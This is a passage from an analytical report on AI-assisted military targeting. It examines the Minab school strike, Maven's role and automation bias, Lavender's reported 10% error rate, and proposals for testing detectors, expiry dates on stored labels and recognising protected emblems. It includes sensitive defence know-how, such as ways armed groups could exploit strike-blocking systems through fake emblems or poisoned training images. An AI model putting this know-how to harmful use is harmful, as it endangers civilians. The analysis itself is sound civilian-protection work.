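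According to the Los Angeles Times, an intelligence analyst noticed the changes as early as 2019 and noted them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database. The correct information never reached the people planning the attack, much like the screener's assessment in Uruzgan that the vehicles were too far away to be outflanking anyone. There were almost seven years to transfer the Minab note between systems, compared with only minutes to pass on the message in Uruzgan.

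Many target records apparently went years without review, although internal rules required staff to revalidate developed targets every three to five years. *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026) cites a former DIA target analyst who described this in a Sky documentary. The analyst also said that staff had fully developed very few of the hundreds of thousands of potential targets in Iran, and that managers considered the level of maintenance acceptable despite repeated warnings. If this one person's account is accurate, the school's record should have been reviewed at least once after the walls went up, unless the site was among those that nobody had fully developed.

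If a share *r* of the buildings in a database changes use each year and nobody checks the labels, the probability that a label is still right after *n* years is (1 − *r*)<sup>*n*</sup>. The table applies this formula, with invented rates, to 1,000 targets whose labels were all correct at the last review.

| Years since the last review | Wrong labels if 0.5% change each year | If 1% change | If 2% change |
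|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 15 | 30 | 59 |
| 5 | 25 | 49 | 96 |
| 10 | 49 | 96 | 183 |

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. On a list of 1,000 buildings, dozens of labels can be wrong even if each one is very probably right. A planner who considers targets one at a time will not notice this. Most of the mislabeled buildings would be empty buildings or warehouses rather than schools.

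A current image would have helped more than any amount of reasoning about the average record. Suppose that a ten-year-old label has a 10% chance of being out of date. Suppose also that a painted playground with its own street gates appears at 60% of buildings that have left military use and at 1% of those that have not. Seeing one then raises the chance that the label is wrong from 10% to 87%:

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.87

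The strike cell in Kabul spent eight hours watching behavior that could have been that of an innocent driver or a bomber. In Minab, clear evidence had been available for years, but apparently nobody with the power to stop the strike looked at it and drew the right conclusion.

According to Völkerrechtsblog, when DIA information is out of date, intelligence officers are expected to consult the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite images, before a strike. In March, investigators were examining that agency's role. The agency uses Maven to highlight areas of interest in its imagery. If Maven's detectors were trained only to find military objects, they probably would not have highlighted a playground, and an analyst who looked only at highlighted areas could have missed it. Nothing published shows whether this happened.

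Reuters reports that the UN mission found the US had relied on intelligence suggesting a senior Iranian commander was at the site, and had not adequately verified that intelligence. This finding and the account of the old record could both be true. If planners believed a commander was at his headquarters, and their database still placed the headquarters in the school building, a correct report could have led them to the wrong address, as Lieutenant General Said thought had happened with the safe house in Kabul. But this is conjecture that combines two separate accounts, and the claim that the building was once a headquarters relies on Amelirad's information.

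### What is known about the part AI played

Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, acknowledged in March that his forces were using "a variety of advanced AI tools" in the war. Officials involved in the investigation have described the tools' part in the Minab strike only anonymously. They told Bloomberg that staff fed the site into Maven with its uncorrected classification, along with other potential targets, and that it was among those recommended for the first day. It is unclear from their account whether software ranked the site highly or people selected it from a list the software had organised. The Guard's navy was a high priority for Central Command, so staff working by hand might also have chosen a building labelled as one of its facilities.

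The same officials said that some staff at Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Bloomberg could not establish why they expected this. If they were wrong, the absence of a warning would have falsely reassured them. In a hypothetical example, staff believe that 10% of old records are wrong and that Maven flags nine out of ten of these, with no false alarms. They would then think an unflagged record had only a 1.1% chance of being wrong. If Maven flags none, the chance is still 10%, about nine times what they believe.

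This is an unusual form of automation bias. Staff at Central Command seem to have trusted a check that the computer may never have performed, whereas the crew in the Tornado shootdown trusted a label that their computer displayed.

It is not publicly known whether a language model helped select the school. Crootof notes that suspicion fell on Claude mainly because Anthropic and the Pentagon had quarrelled publicly, a few days before the strike, over whether Claude was reliable enough for autonomous weapons. Völkerrechtsblog reports that the military had used Claude within Maven to analyse incoming intelligence, and that the system reportedly generated target recommendations. Woodcock and Dorsey cite reports that Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, generated 2,000 of about 5,000 targets engaged in the first 96 hours, but Völkerrechtsblog puts the total for the same period at nearly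 2,000. These totals differ too much for either to be a reliable basis for estimating the share of targets that came from a model. Neither article links any model to the Minab target.

The missing evidence probably exists. Maven's records might show who opened the school's entry, whether the screen displayed the date of the last review, whether anybody called up a recent image, and how long the approval took. These details would help establish whether the display was misleading, people ignored a warning, or they never made a check.

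### Did speed cause the error?

Critics of AI in this case mostly argue that it spreads old mistakes faster, and few claim that it mistook the school for a base. Woodcock and Dorsey say that AI probably did not create the faulty intelligence but turned it into operational decisions very quickly, leaving fewer opportunities to verify it. They value what they call friction, the delays in which somebody might doubt a label or check it. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official now at the Carnegie Endowment, similarly says in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) that operators have very little time to review each target and that a design flaw can have outsized effects because software does so much of the work of combining intelligence.

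The pace of the war supports their concern. US forces hit more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, an average of about 340 a day. Cooper said that AI had reduced some processes from hours or days to seconds. Bloomberg's sources said that staff used to spend hours preparing lists of proposed targets, but needed only several minutes with Maven.

But a tool that saves hours on making the list could leave more time for checking it. If checking a recent image of each site took half an hour (an invented figure), 50 analysts could check 1,000 sites in ten hours. That seems feasible when the attacker chooses the date of the attack. According to the officials, the administration's demand for an overwhelming first assault left less time to finalise targets. Maven made it possible to meet that demand without using the saved time for checks, but people decided to do so.

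Speed has also had benefits. The Washington Institute quotes the head of Air Force Special Operations Command as saying that AI had cut the time needed to get threat intelligence to aircrew from 20 or 30 minutes to two or three seconds. A late warning can kill the crew. The case for speed is much weaker for a school building that has stood in the same place for years, because it presents no such emergency.

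### Blaming the technology or the process

Crootof argues that blaming AI for the school strike would be a mistake even if an investigation confirms that AI played a part. Crootof instead faults how the Pentagon chooses targets, which had led to similar mistakes before. US forces killed at least 42 people at a hospital in Afghanistan in 2015 and ten in the Kabul strike, and Crootof attributes both attacks to confirmation bias among the people involved. According to Crootof, bad data probably led to the school strike, and the military had abandoned practices it had developed to catch such errors, for instance by cutting most of its civilian protection staff.

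Crootof accepts that AI can magnify old errors and add new ones, and that putting a person in the loop does not solve the problem because people defer to machines. Crootof therefore wants the Pentagon to redesign the whole process, including how people and software work together. Much of the disagreement is about emphasis. Woodcock and Dorsey ask how the software changes the conditions in which people make judgments, and they also consider it too narrow to ask whether AI misidentified the school.

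The difference matters more for what the Pentagon should do next. Removing or limiting Maven would prevent similar strikes if the technology was the main cause, but if the process was to blame, the same outdated record could reach a paper target list and cause the same deaths. The published evidence favours the second explanation. The record was wrong before it entered Maven, the analyst's correction sat in a separate system, and the people who could have ordered a new review did not. The officials' account of over-reliance, which became public months after Crootof wrote, strengthens the case that Maven contributed. Maven may have given staff a reason to skip a check they would otherwise have made. Without it, planners might also have had to work from a shorter list that left out the school, though nobody outside the investigation can say.

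Larry Lewis, who has advised the State and Defense Departments on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from "false assumptions that go unchallenged". He thinks AI that copies existing tasks will speed up such errors. Lewis considers it less important whether a person or a machine decides than whether somebody checks the answer afterwards. He also points out that militaries rarely ask suppliers for features that would prevent civilian harm.

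Natali Gbele writes on Völkerrechtsblog that the military's preliminary findings attribute the misidentification to a common human error in wartime rather than to the technology. Gbele objects that the label "human error" may be too neat when software has shaped the information on which people decide. The objection is fair, but by the same reasoning, the software's part cannot be separated from that of the people who supplied an old record and trusted the result.

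Palantir says that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. Two people familiar with its contracts told Bloomberg that the government is primarily responsible for the quality of what goes into Maven. They also said that users of such tools often work on assumptions that differ from the contract. Palantir's reply is consistent with the public evidence about the record, but in it the company does not say whether anyone had told Maven's users that the software would not look for stale entries. Several former senior officers work for Palantir, some of them at Central Command's headquarters, where they keep the software running.

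After the strike, Palantir added functions that recheck the underlying intelligence and flag inconsistencies or reasons to disqualify a target. A person familiar with the work said these had already caught some anomalies. This suggests the check some staff had expected was technically possible, but it does not show that Palantir had promised it before the strike or that it would have caught this record.

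### Findings that the Pentagon has not released

By early March a preliminary military review had concluded that the US was probably responsible. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then announced a formal investigation under a general from outside Central Command and promised, "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it." O'Connor reports that the findings were still unreleased on 26 November, almost nine months after the strike.

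The delays seem to have begun well before the autumn. In July CNN reported that the Pentagon had held up an intelligence review related to the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. By September, officials were telling Bloomberg that the main investigation had been nearly complete for several months. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reports that Hegseth's advisers told staff in October that they meant to withhold the report until after the 3 November elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was continuing and it had no updates.

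The US has not publicly accepted responsibility. A senior administration official told Bloomberg that the country "does not target civilians", which does not address the allegation of mistaken identity. President Trump suggested in March that Iran or somebody else had fired the missile, and said in the summer that he did not think it was the US. The officials who spoke to Bloomberg said some Pentagon staff had known within hours that the US had fired it.

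The UN mission went further than the reported American findings, saying in September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the US had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It found that the US had failed to do everything feasible to verify the target and had acted recklessly, aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian building. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the preliminary findings showed a violation of the laws of war and could not be reduced to "a blameless mistake".

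The evidence of a failure to verify is strong, since the signs were public and taking a few minutes to look at an image would have endangered nobody. Recklessness is harder to establish from outside because it depends on what the people who ordered the strike knew. An analyst's note from 2019 shows that somebody in the US government knew about the changes, but the note was stored in a system that was not used for targeting. Woodcock and Dorsey argue that commanders should have known of the risk because of the warnings about the database. That is a lower standard than the awareness the UN mission described. Proof that commanders had heard the warnings would bring the case closer to the mission's standard, and the unreleased report may contain it.

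Congress may force at least a limited disclosure. The House Armed Services Committee's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the committee its final report within 30 days of completion, and the Senate's draft also calls for the release of the Minab report and other investigations of civilian harm. Negotiators were still working on a joint text in October. The House's 30-day period would begin only when the report was complete, and the Pentagon said that month that the investigation was still under way.

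## Designing and testing a detector to expose wrong assumptions

A test can expose a wrong assumption only if it includes cases where the assumption fails. If engineers test a car-bomb detector on car bombs and ordinary traffic, they may never learn how it labels a family loading water containers into a car.

In most of the earlier cases, people made the wrong inference, and better software might not have stopped them. But many of the tests for a detector would also work on a written rule or a strike cell. In *Testing the Limits*, Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue that militaries should evaluate the whole system, including the model, its data and displays, the operators, the chain of command and the pace of work. A model that does acceptably on a fixed benchmark may do much worse when staff have seconds to judge each of thousands of results.

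### Harmless look-alikes

A look-alike test consists of harmless scenes that contain the suspicious sign, such as people loading water cans, gas cylinders and drums of cooking oil for a car-bomb detector, or armed guards riding on food trucks for software that looks for hijackings. Aid work supplies many more examples. According to Just Security, aid groups often travel in organised convoys and armoured vehicles, work from secure compounds and keep in regular contact with armed groups to avoid being attacked.

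A detector can score well overall and still fail on every harmless scene that resembles a threat. In a hypothetical test of 10,000 harmless clips, 20 show people loading water. A detector that raises a false alarm on all 20 and on nothing else has a false positive rate of 0.2%. Its supplier could fairly advertise it as 99.8% correct, even though its false positive rate for people loading water is 100%. A buyer would notice only if the supplier reported the results for look-alike scenes separately.

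Testers also have to define the correct output, which for closed containers is "containers, contents unknown". A camera cannot see inside them, so the label "water" is as much a guess as "explosives". Testers could film the same men loading the same car twice, once with water and once with dummy explosives in identical containers. A detector that told the two apart would have to be using some accidental clue, such as the time of day each clip was filmed.

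According to Just Security, the data used to train military models consist largely of combat and lawful targets, and civilian life seems to be missing or treated as background. If so, testers would have to stage the harmless scenes or collect them from relief operations. There seem to be no published results of such a test on a targeting system in use, so the case for testing rests on reasoning and on the kinds of mistake users have reported.

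### Testing in the place of use

A detector can pass its tests at home and fail abroad. Human Rights Watch warns that data from one conflict may be unsuitable for testing a system meant for another, and that simulations and trials reveal only some of the ways an AI system can fail. Just Security proposes that US regional commanders sign off, before deployment, that a system has been validated for the aid groups and civilian conditions where it will be used. Such a check could have caught Maven's poor results in snow, or the Patriot criteria that covered missiles Iraq did not fire.

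A detector's approval should also lapse when conditions change. If engineers validate it in spring, when few cars carry water, their results are little evidence of how it will perform in August, when the taps have run dry and more cars carry water.

Shoker and Dorsey describe a Pentagon report on a "civilian environment layer" for Maven and an AI assistant, which reportedly cut the time needed to validate information about civilians by 97% in an Army exercise. The time saved does not show that the information was right. A better measure would be the share of a town's working schools, clinics and water points, as listed by residents, that appears in the layer. The Pentagon centre that developed these tools shrank from about 40 staff to nine during 2025, so it has few people left to make such comparisons.

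### Calibration and refusing to classify

To check a system's calibration, testers collect cases in which they know the truth, group them by the confidence the system gave, and count how often it was right. If 200 alarms have a score of about 90%, about 180 of them should be real. The experimental Air Force program that was right 25% of the time would have been right on 50. This check catches overconfidence as long as the testers use the sensor and viewing angle that the system will have in the field.

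Good calibration in one place does not carry over to another with a different base rate. In the earlier car example, a single sign gave a 67% chance of a bomb where one watched car in ten carried one, and 1.8% where one in 1,000 did. A program calibrated in the first setting would go on reporting 67% in the second. Its users can correct the score if they know both base rates:

new odds = old odds × (new base odds ÷ old base odds)

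Here that gives 2 × (1/999 ÷ 1/9) ≈ 0.018, or 1.8%. Even a rough estimate of the base rates would reveal an error this large.

Calibration also requires reliable records of what each target really was, to compare with the detector's scores. Real attacks are rare, and a strike can destroy the evidence. After the Kabul strike, officers mistook burning gas for proof of a bomb. If analysts had recorded that case as a confirmed car bomb, a faulty detector would have looked better calibrated.

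*The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts* (Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, 2026) explains that a detector can label an object correctly only if its library includes that kind of object. Without an "unknown" category, a program may give an unfamiliar object the nearest label it has. Designers can add a second check that measures how far an image lies from the training data and withholds the label if the distance is too great.

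When a detector refuses to classify objects it finds unfamiliar, it also loses some correct answers. In an invented example, a detector examines 1,000 objects, 900 familiar and 100 unfamiliar. It is right about 90% of the familiar objects and 25% of the unfamiliar ones.

| | Labels given | Wrong labels | Share wrong | Left for people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No refusals | 1,000 | 165 | 16.5% | 0 |
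| Refuses 80% of unfamiliar and 10% of familiar objects | 830 | 96 | 11.6% | 170 |

The refusals remove 69 wrong labels but leave people with 170 objects to examine. If those people are short of time and treat "unknown" as suspicious, the refusals could do more harm than good, so under the rules an unknown object must not count as a target.

Refusing to classify unfamiliar inputs helps protect a detector against distribution shift, but not against a bad proxy. A man loading water containers into a Corolla would resemble the examples used to train a car bomb detector, so the detector would mislabel the scene with high confidence.

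### Lavender and its reported 10% error rate

Reports about Lavender, an Israeli military system, show how much a single error rate can leave out. +972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) draws on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software learned the characteristics of known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad from surveillance data, then scored almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 for how likely they were to be a militant. About two weeks into the war, staff checked a random sample of several hundred people it had selected and judged the system 90% accurate in identifying links to Hamas. The army then let officers adopt its lists without examining the intelligence behind them. At its peak, the officers said, the system marked 37,000 people.

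The Guardian's *‘The machine did it coldly’* (2024) reports the same testimony and attributes the sampling to Unit 8200, the intelligence unit that developed the system. If the officers are right, software assessed each person first, and people decided to act on the result with very little checking.

The Israeli military (IDF) rejects this account. It told the newspaper that Lavender was "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of operatives whom forces could attack. It denied using AI to identify terrorists or predict who is one, and said analysts must verify each target independently. Part of the dispute may be about words, since software that cross-references sources can also rank people. The officers' claim that they did not verify targets in practice could be true even if the rules required them to. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) notes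 that the military does not appear to deny using digital technology to produce targets on a large scale. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cautions that outsiders cannot fully judge the reported claims without access to the military's systems.

Taken at face value, the sample answers one question well and leaves others open.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of the people marked were wrongly marked? | About 10%, or 3,700 of 37,000, if the sample represents the whole list |
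| What share of everyone else in Gaza was wrongly marked? | About 0.16%, or one person in 600, on the same assumption |
| How many militants did the system miss? | The sample cannot show this, because it contained only people whom the system had selected |
| How often did a strike on a marked person's home kill somebody else? | The sample cannot show this either |

The first two answers, 0.16% and 10%, describe the same 3,700 people, so a supplier could quote the lower figure and a critic the higher one. As with the Patriot, an officer deciding whether to attack needs to know the share of alarms that are wrong, which here is 10%.

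Even that figure is uncertain. The exact numbers are not public, but if the sample contained 300 people and 30 were misidentified, sampling error alone means the true error rate could be from about 7% to 14%, or 2,600 to 5,200 people on the full list.

The list also changed after the check. An officer told +972 Magazine that on days without enough targets "we attacked at a lower threshold", and that the number of people marked depended on where the army set the threshold. Lowering it adds the people with the lowest confidence scores. Suppose the sample came from a list of 20,000 people with 10% errors, and a lower threshold added 17,000 people with 30% errors. The full list would then contain 7,100 mistakes, or 19%, while officers still quoted 10%.

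The rate also depends on what the checkers counted as correct. According to +972 Magazine, they checked for affiliation with Hamas, which is broader than membership of its military wing. A source who worked with the team that trained Lavender said the team had loosely labelled civil defence workers as Hamas operatives in the training data. If the checkers used the same definition, they would have counted a wrongly marked civil defence worker as correct. The Guardian reports pre-war estimates of 25,000 to 30,000 members for Hamas's military wing. If 90% of the 37,000 had been correct, that would be 33,300 people, more than the highest estimate. The estimates may have been too low, and they exclude Islamic Jihad, but a loose definition would also explain the difference.

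The mistakes also followed a pattern. +972 Magazine's sources said that the system sometimes marked police and civil defence workers, relatives of militants, people who shared a name and nickname with a militant, and people using a phone that had once belonged to an operative. A random sample of a few hundred people might contain only a handful of look-alikes from each of these groups. A look-alike test would have deliberately included a hundred civil defence workers and counted how many the system marked. Human Rights Watch (2024) similarly found that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations.

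### Setting the threshold for action

If the officers' account is right, the demand for targets helped to set Lavender's threshold. Decision theory sets it by the costs of the two kinds of error. Let *p* be the probability that a threat is real, C1 the cost of a false positive and C2 the cost of a false negative. Firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C1, because it does harm when the person is harmless. Holding fire has an expected cost of *p* × C2. Firing is therefore the less costly choice only if

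*p* > C1 / (C1 + C2)

In an invented example, a car is parked in a courtyard. A mistaken strike would kill 10 civilians, and a bomb that reached its target would kill 30 people. The threshold is 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%.

The formula assumes that a correct strike harms nobody else. If the strike would also kill nine bystanders when the driver really is a bomber, it saves 21 lives instead of 30, and the threshold rises to 10/31, or 32%. The threshold also depends on what else the defenders could do. If they can close a road so that a missed bomb would kill only two people, the threshold becomes 10/12, or 83%, ignoring the bystanders. If the strike would kill the bystanders and the defenders can close the road, a strike kills more people than it saves even when the driver is certainly a bomber.

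These thresholds are useful only if the probability is accurate. In the earlier car example, treating three signs as independent gave 85%, above all three thresholds, but the signs were partly related and the true figure was 5.5%, below all three. Questioning the 85% would help the commander more than refining the estimates of harm.

The formula can also give answers that the law forbids. If a mistake would kill one person and a missed threat would kill 1,000, the threshold is about 0.1%, so the formula would allow an attack on someone who is 99.9% likely to be harmless. Wood (2026), in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*, quotes the legal duty not to "make civilians the object of attack" and argues that critics of autonomous weapons misunderstand it. Lawyers may disagree about what the duty means for machines, but such an attack would be very hard to reconcile with the presumption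 of civilian status. Designers can therefore use the formula to require more certainty than the law does, but never less. Many people also believe that killing an innocent person is worse than failing to prevent a death. That belief should be included in C1, which raises the threshold.

*Developing a Trusted Human-AI Network for Humanitarian Benefit* (Devitt, Scholz and colleagues, 2021) expresses a similar idea without a formula, saying that the evidence required should grow with the humanitarian risk. Shoker and Dorsey distrust numerical thresholds for judgements that depend on context, because such thresholds can steer commanders towards the machine's choice. That is a good reason not to let software fire a weapon whenever a score passes a threshold. Designers still have to set a threshold for an alarm, however, and using the formula requires them to write down how much harm they assume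 each kind of error would cause.

### Expiry dates on stored labels

The label on the Minab school was wrong because nobody had updated it. Giving each label an expiry date would address this. Each label would include the date somebody last confirmed it. After a set time, the software would change the label to "unverified" and keep the site off any strike list until an analyst had looked at a recent image.

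The right interval depends on how fast the facts change. If a share *r* of labels goes out of date in each period, the share that is wrong reaches a limit *e* after

*T* = ln(1 − *e*) / ln(1 − *r*)

periods. The table uses a limit of 3% and invented rates of change.

| Label | Rate of change | Time until 3% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Use of a building, in a stable town | 0.5% a year | 6 years |
| Use of a building, in a growing town | 2% a year | 18 months |
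| Who is carrying a phone, in wartime | 5% a week | 4 days |

The last row matters for systems such as Lavender, which reportedly depended on linking a person to a phone. One of +972 Magazine's sources said that people in Gaza constantly changed phones during the war or gave them to relatives. If a Hamas member gave his old phone to his brother, the system could lead to a strike on the house where the brother was using it, and checking the man's membership would not catch the mistake.

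A date that the software enforces is harder to ignore than the review rules that the US military already had. But staff with a backlog of thousands of records may renew them without checking them, and old errors would then carry recent dates. To guard against this, the software could require a new image with each renewal and store it with the name of the person who examined it.

### Showing what the camera saw

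On many displays, an observation and the inference drawn from it would look the same. "Explosives loaded" and "containers loaded" take up the same space on a screen, but only one describes what a camera can see. A better display would keep them in separate fields:

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Seen | Two men put containers in the boot of a white car at 14:10 |
| Not visible | What the containers hold |
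| Inferred | Possible explosives, because an intercepted message mentions supplies |
| Harmless explanations | Drinking water, cooking oil, fuel for a generator |
| What would tell them apart | Earlier footage of the men filling the containers |

Keeping the original observation with a claim would help most when the claim passes from one team to another. In Uruzgan, a claim about one possible weapon grew within two minutes into a claim that dozens of people were carrying weapons. If the original observation had been passed on too, the commander could have seen how little evidence supported the claim.

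Software can also show which part of an image produced a label. Suppose a classifier gives a fishing boat similar scores for "military" and "civilian". If a heat map shows that the military score comes almost entirely from a harpoon on the bow, the operator can dismiss that score.

Direct evidence that such displays prevent errors is lacking. In the closest experiment, in 2024, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues showed people simulated battlefield scenes and asked them to shoot or hold fire, with or without labels from a commercial program called Athena AI. In simple scenes, where participants trusted their own eyes, the labels made no significant difference. The researchers conclude that some of the fears about such software may be premature and some of the optimism unfounded. But the strikes in Kabul and Uruzgan involved poor video and ambiguous acts, and it is still unclear how labels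 affect decisions in such cases, where an operator who cannot see clearly has more reason to rely on them.

Staff may also soon stop reading the list of harmless explanations if "drinking water" appears beside every container. The last field in the table is probably the most useful because it gives the watchers something specific to look for.

### Protected emblems and aid groups' logos

The red cross, red crescent and red crystal identify people, units, buildings and transports that have specific protection under the Geneva Conventions, such as medical staff, hospitals and ambulances (ICRC, 2021). Anyone who intentionally attacks a person or object bearing one of these emblems commits a war crime, according to Just Security.

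An aid group's logo has no such status. World Central Kitchen's staff had legal protection as civilians and relief workers, and the logo on their cars only identified them. The emblem does not create protection either. The ICRC describes it as a means of making protected functions visible, so a medic who loses an armband is still protected. Software needs to treat the two kinds of marking differently, because the three emblems rarely change, while there are many logos and they differ from one war to the next.

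The ICRC's *Modern Warfare; Timeless Emblems* describes a project to mark digital assets, such as a hospital's computer systems, with a "digital emblem" so that people conducting cyber operations can recognise that they are protected. The emblem would not help anyone recognise an ambulance on a dark road, though the term might suggest otherwise. The ICRC has chosen a technical design, and an international Red Cross and Red Crescent conference has encouraged further work.

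*A next-generation protective emblem* (Hinck, Schöttler and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system that might prevent attacks on hospitals. A hospital would send out a constant radar signal. An approaching weapon would look up the location in a database of protected sites, then signal an electronic tag in the building and check its reply. If all the responses matched, the weapon would abort the attack. The system needs a working connection to the database, which may be unavailable in war. It also doesn't suit ambulances, because they have no fixed position to look up.

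### Pass/fail tests for recognising emblems

A 2026 Just Security article proposes that the Pentagon require targeting software to pass a test showing that it does not recommend a strike when a protected emblem is present. According to the article, no such requirement exists. The article also proposes that the Red Cross convene a working group on training data and standards for recognising both emblems and aid workers.

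Recognising a clear emblem does not seem technically difficult. Devitt and colleagues report that a standard object detector found red crosses on tents and trucks. Athena AI also looks for people who are injured or surrendering and alerts the operator that they are not lawful targets. In *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence*, Roberson, Bornstein and colleagues (2022) say that its developers wrote a 70-page legal and ethical framework, which they review every six months, and made the software's confidence visible to users. The article gives no accuracy figures, and one of its writers works for the company behind Athena AI. In an earlier experiment by UNSW (2023), an Australian university, actors carried weapons and protected symbols in front of a camera on a disabled weapon. A researcher on the project told Riotact (2023) that the software could detect a red cross or red crescent, but that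 does not show how often it misses one in dust, at a distance or at an angle.

A pass/fail test needs a maximum acceptable miss rate. If a system recognises the emblem in *n* independent trials without a failure, testers can be 95% confident only that its miss rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a miss rate below 1% therefore takes about 300 successes in a row, and showing one below 0.1% takes about 3,000. Three thousand frames of one parked ambulance would not count as independent trials, because they are nearly identical. The trials have to vary the vehicle, light, weather, height and sensor.

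Software that never recommended a strike would pass the proposed test every time, so the testers also have to record how often the system wrongly reports an emblem. If false warnings are frequent, commanders may switch them off.

Passing the test would not help if the sensor cannot show the marking. Devitt and colleagues point out that a pilot using an infrared sensor may be unable to see a coloured marking. They cite attacks on hospitals in Afghanistan and Yemen, and report that the hospitals displayed a red crescent and had given their positions to the forces that hit them. The test should therefore use the sensors that crews use at night. Where the emblem is invisible, the remedy is a marking visible in infrared or on radar and a good record of hospital locations.

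The World Central Kitchen convoy was marked with a logo rather than a protected emblem, so the proposed test would not have covered it even in daylight. The proposed working group could add logos to the training data, and the local sign-off could require a current list of logos for each theatre.

A harder objection is that software that learns marked vehicles are safe may treat unmarked ones as dangerous. Ahmadi's Corolla had no emblem, and neither did the vehicles in Uruzgan. The size of this effect depends on how many harmless vehicles are marked. Suppose that one vehicle in 1,000 is a real threat and that no threat carries an emblem. If 1% of harmless vehicles are marked, a missing emblem barely raises the probability of a threat, from 0.100% to 0.101%. If 90% are marked, as might happen on a road used mostly by aid groups, the probability rises about tenfold to 1%, though the unmarked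 vehicle is still 99% likely to be harmless.

Testers can check how a detector treats a missing emblem by erasing the emblem from a set of images and running the detector on them again. Erasing it may lift an automatic block on a strike, but it should not raise the threat score more than the local figures justify.

### Designs that block a strike

Some designers want software that can block an attack as well as warn against it. The roboticist Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", a module that uses the laws of war and the rules for an operation to control what an armed robot may do. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) objects that such a module must first classify the scene correctly, and that telling fighters from civilians is extremely hard when fighters wear no uniform. If the governor received false information that a car held a bomb, it could permit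 an attack even while applying the law correctly.

Devitt and colleagues describe a more modest design, MinAI, which blocks strikes on protected objects. Spotting a red cross is a much easier task for software than deciding who is a combatant. If MinAI misses an emblem, the attack goes ahead as it would have without the software. A false detection, however, may block a strike on a real threat.

A missed emblem could leave civilians worse off than having no such software if staff take the lack of a warning as clearance, as some apparently did with Maven before the Minab strike. In an invented example, 5% of the buildings on a list are clinics with emblems on their roofs, and by day the program spots 60% of them without false alarms. A building that triggers no warning by day still has about a 2% chance of being a clinic. At night, if the camera cannot show the emblem, the chance stays at 5%.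 The display should then read "emblem not visible with this sensor" instead of "no emblem found".

Armed groups can exploit a block by painting a red cross on a weapons truck. They can also tamper with training images so that a system fails to recognise real emblems, a danger that both Just Security and Hinck and colleagues raise. Just Security responds that one side's abuse of an emblem does not release the other from its duty to protect civilians. This is legally correct, but it won't persuade a commander who thinks the truck is about to attack. It would be more practical for the block to pause the strike while somebody checks whose vehicle it is. Hinck and colleagues suggest that a person could intervene when the signals are unclear. They also note that an authority could issue and revoke each electronic emblem individually, though misuse would be harder to document because nobody can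 photograph a radio signal.

Hinck and colleagues also proposed reversing the burden of marking. Every weapon would carry an electronic tag, and an attacking system would treat anyone without a tag as protected. This fits the presumption of civilian status much better than asking civilians to prove that they are harmless, and Ahmadi would have needed no emblem. But every manufacturer would have to fit the tags, every army would have to add them to its existing weapons, and a fighter could escape attack by removing the tag from his weapon.

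## Reviewing a target before the strike

Even when a detector is well tested, people must still decide whether a target is what it appears to be. The review before a strike is their last chance to catch a wrong assumption, and international law requires it. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions, requires attackers to take constant care to spare civilians and to do everything feasible to verify that a target is military. The United States has never ratified the protocol, but according to Just Security, customary law binds it to matching duties.

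### The presumption of civilian status and the duty to verify

The protocol also requires attackers to presume, in case of doubt, that a person is a civilian. The US military long rejected this rule, and from 2015 its Law of War Manual stated that customary law contained no such presumption. This was still the official position when a strike cell followed Zemari Ahmadi through Kabul in 2021. The Pentagon reversed its position in July 2023. Commanders now "must presume that persons or objects are protected" from attack unless the information available indicates that they are military objectives, according to Articles of War's *2023 DoD Manual Revision*.

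The presumption sets no standard for how much evidence is needed to overcome it. The cell in Kabul thought it had plenty of evidence against Ahmadi, so the new wording might not have saved him. It would have mattered more for his cousin, whom the cell suspected only because he walked up to the car.

Opponents think the change will lead to more deaths. The earlier manual, quoted in another post on Articles of War, warned that fighters might exploit a presumption of civilian status and that defenders might stop keeping military targets away from civilians. *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) argues that the change could endanger both groups. The concern about exploitation is reasonable, but the Taliban fought without uniforms throughout the years when the manual denied that the presumption existed, so the new rule can at most have strengthened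 an incentive that fighters already had.

Lawyers also disagree about whether the revision changed anything in practice. Michael Meier wrote that the presumption already reflected what US forces did. According to a reply published in Articles of War, the joint targeting manual that Meier had cited contained neither "presume" nor "presumption". The military revised that manual in September 2024, so its wording may have changed.

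Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* reports that the 2023 revision also added a section on feasible precautions for verifying targets. Which precautions are feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. Human Rights Watch argues that a force cannot excuse a missing check by citing time pressure it created itself, for example by adopting software that speeds up its attacks. The argument is strong for Minab, where the attacker chose the date, but weaker for Kabul, where ISIS-K had created the time pressure.

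### Reasonable certainty and near certainty

The rules of engagement in Kabul and Uruzgan required "reasonable certainty", while many other US strikes needed "near certainty". The military has not published a numerical threshold for either standard. A 2022 Pentagon reform plan required the Joint Staff to standardise the words that staff use for levels of certainty. The Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) doubted that the Joint Staff's work met the plan's intent and called for common standards of positive identification.

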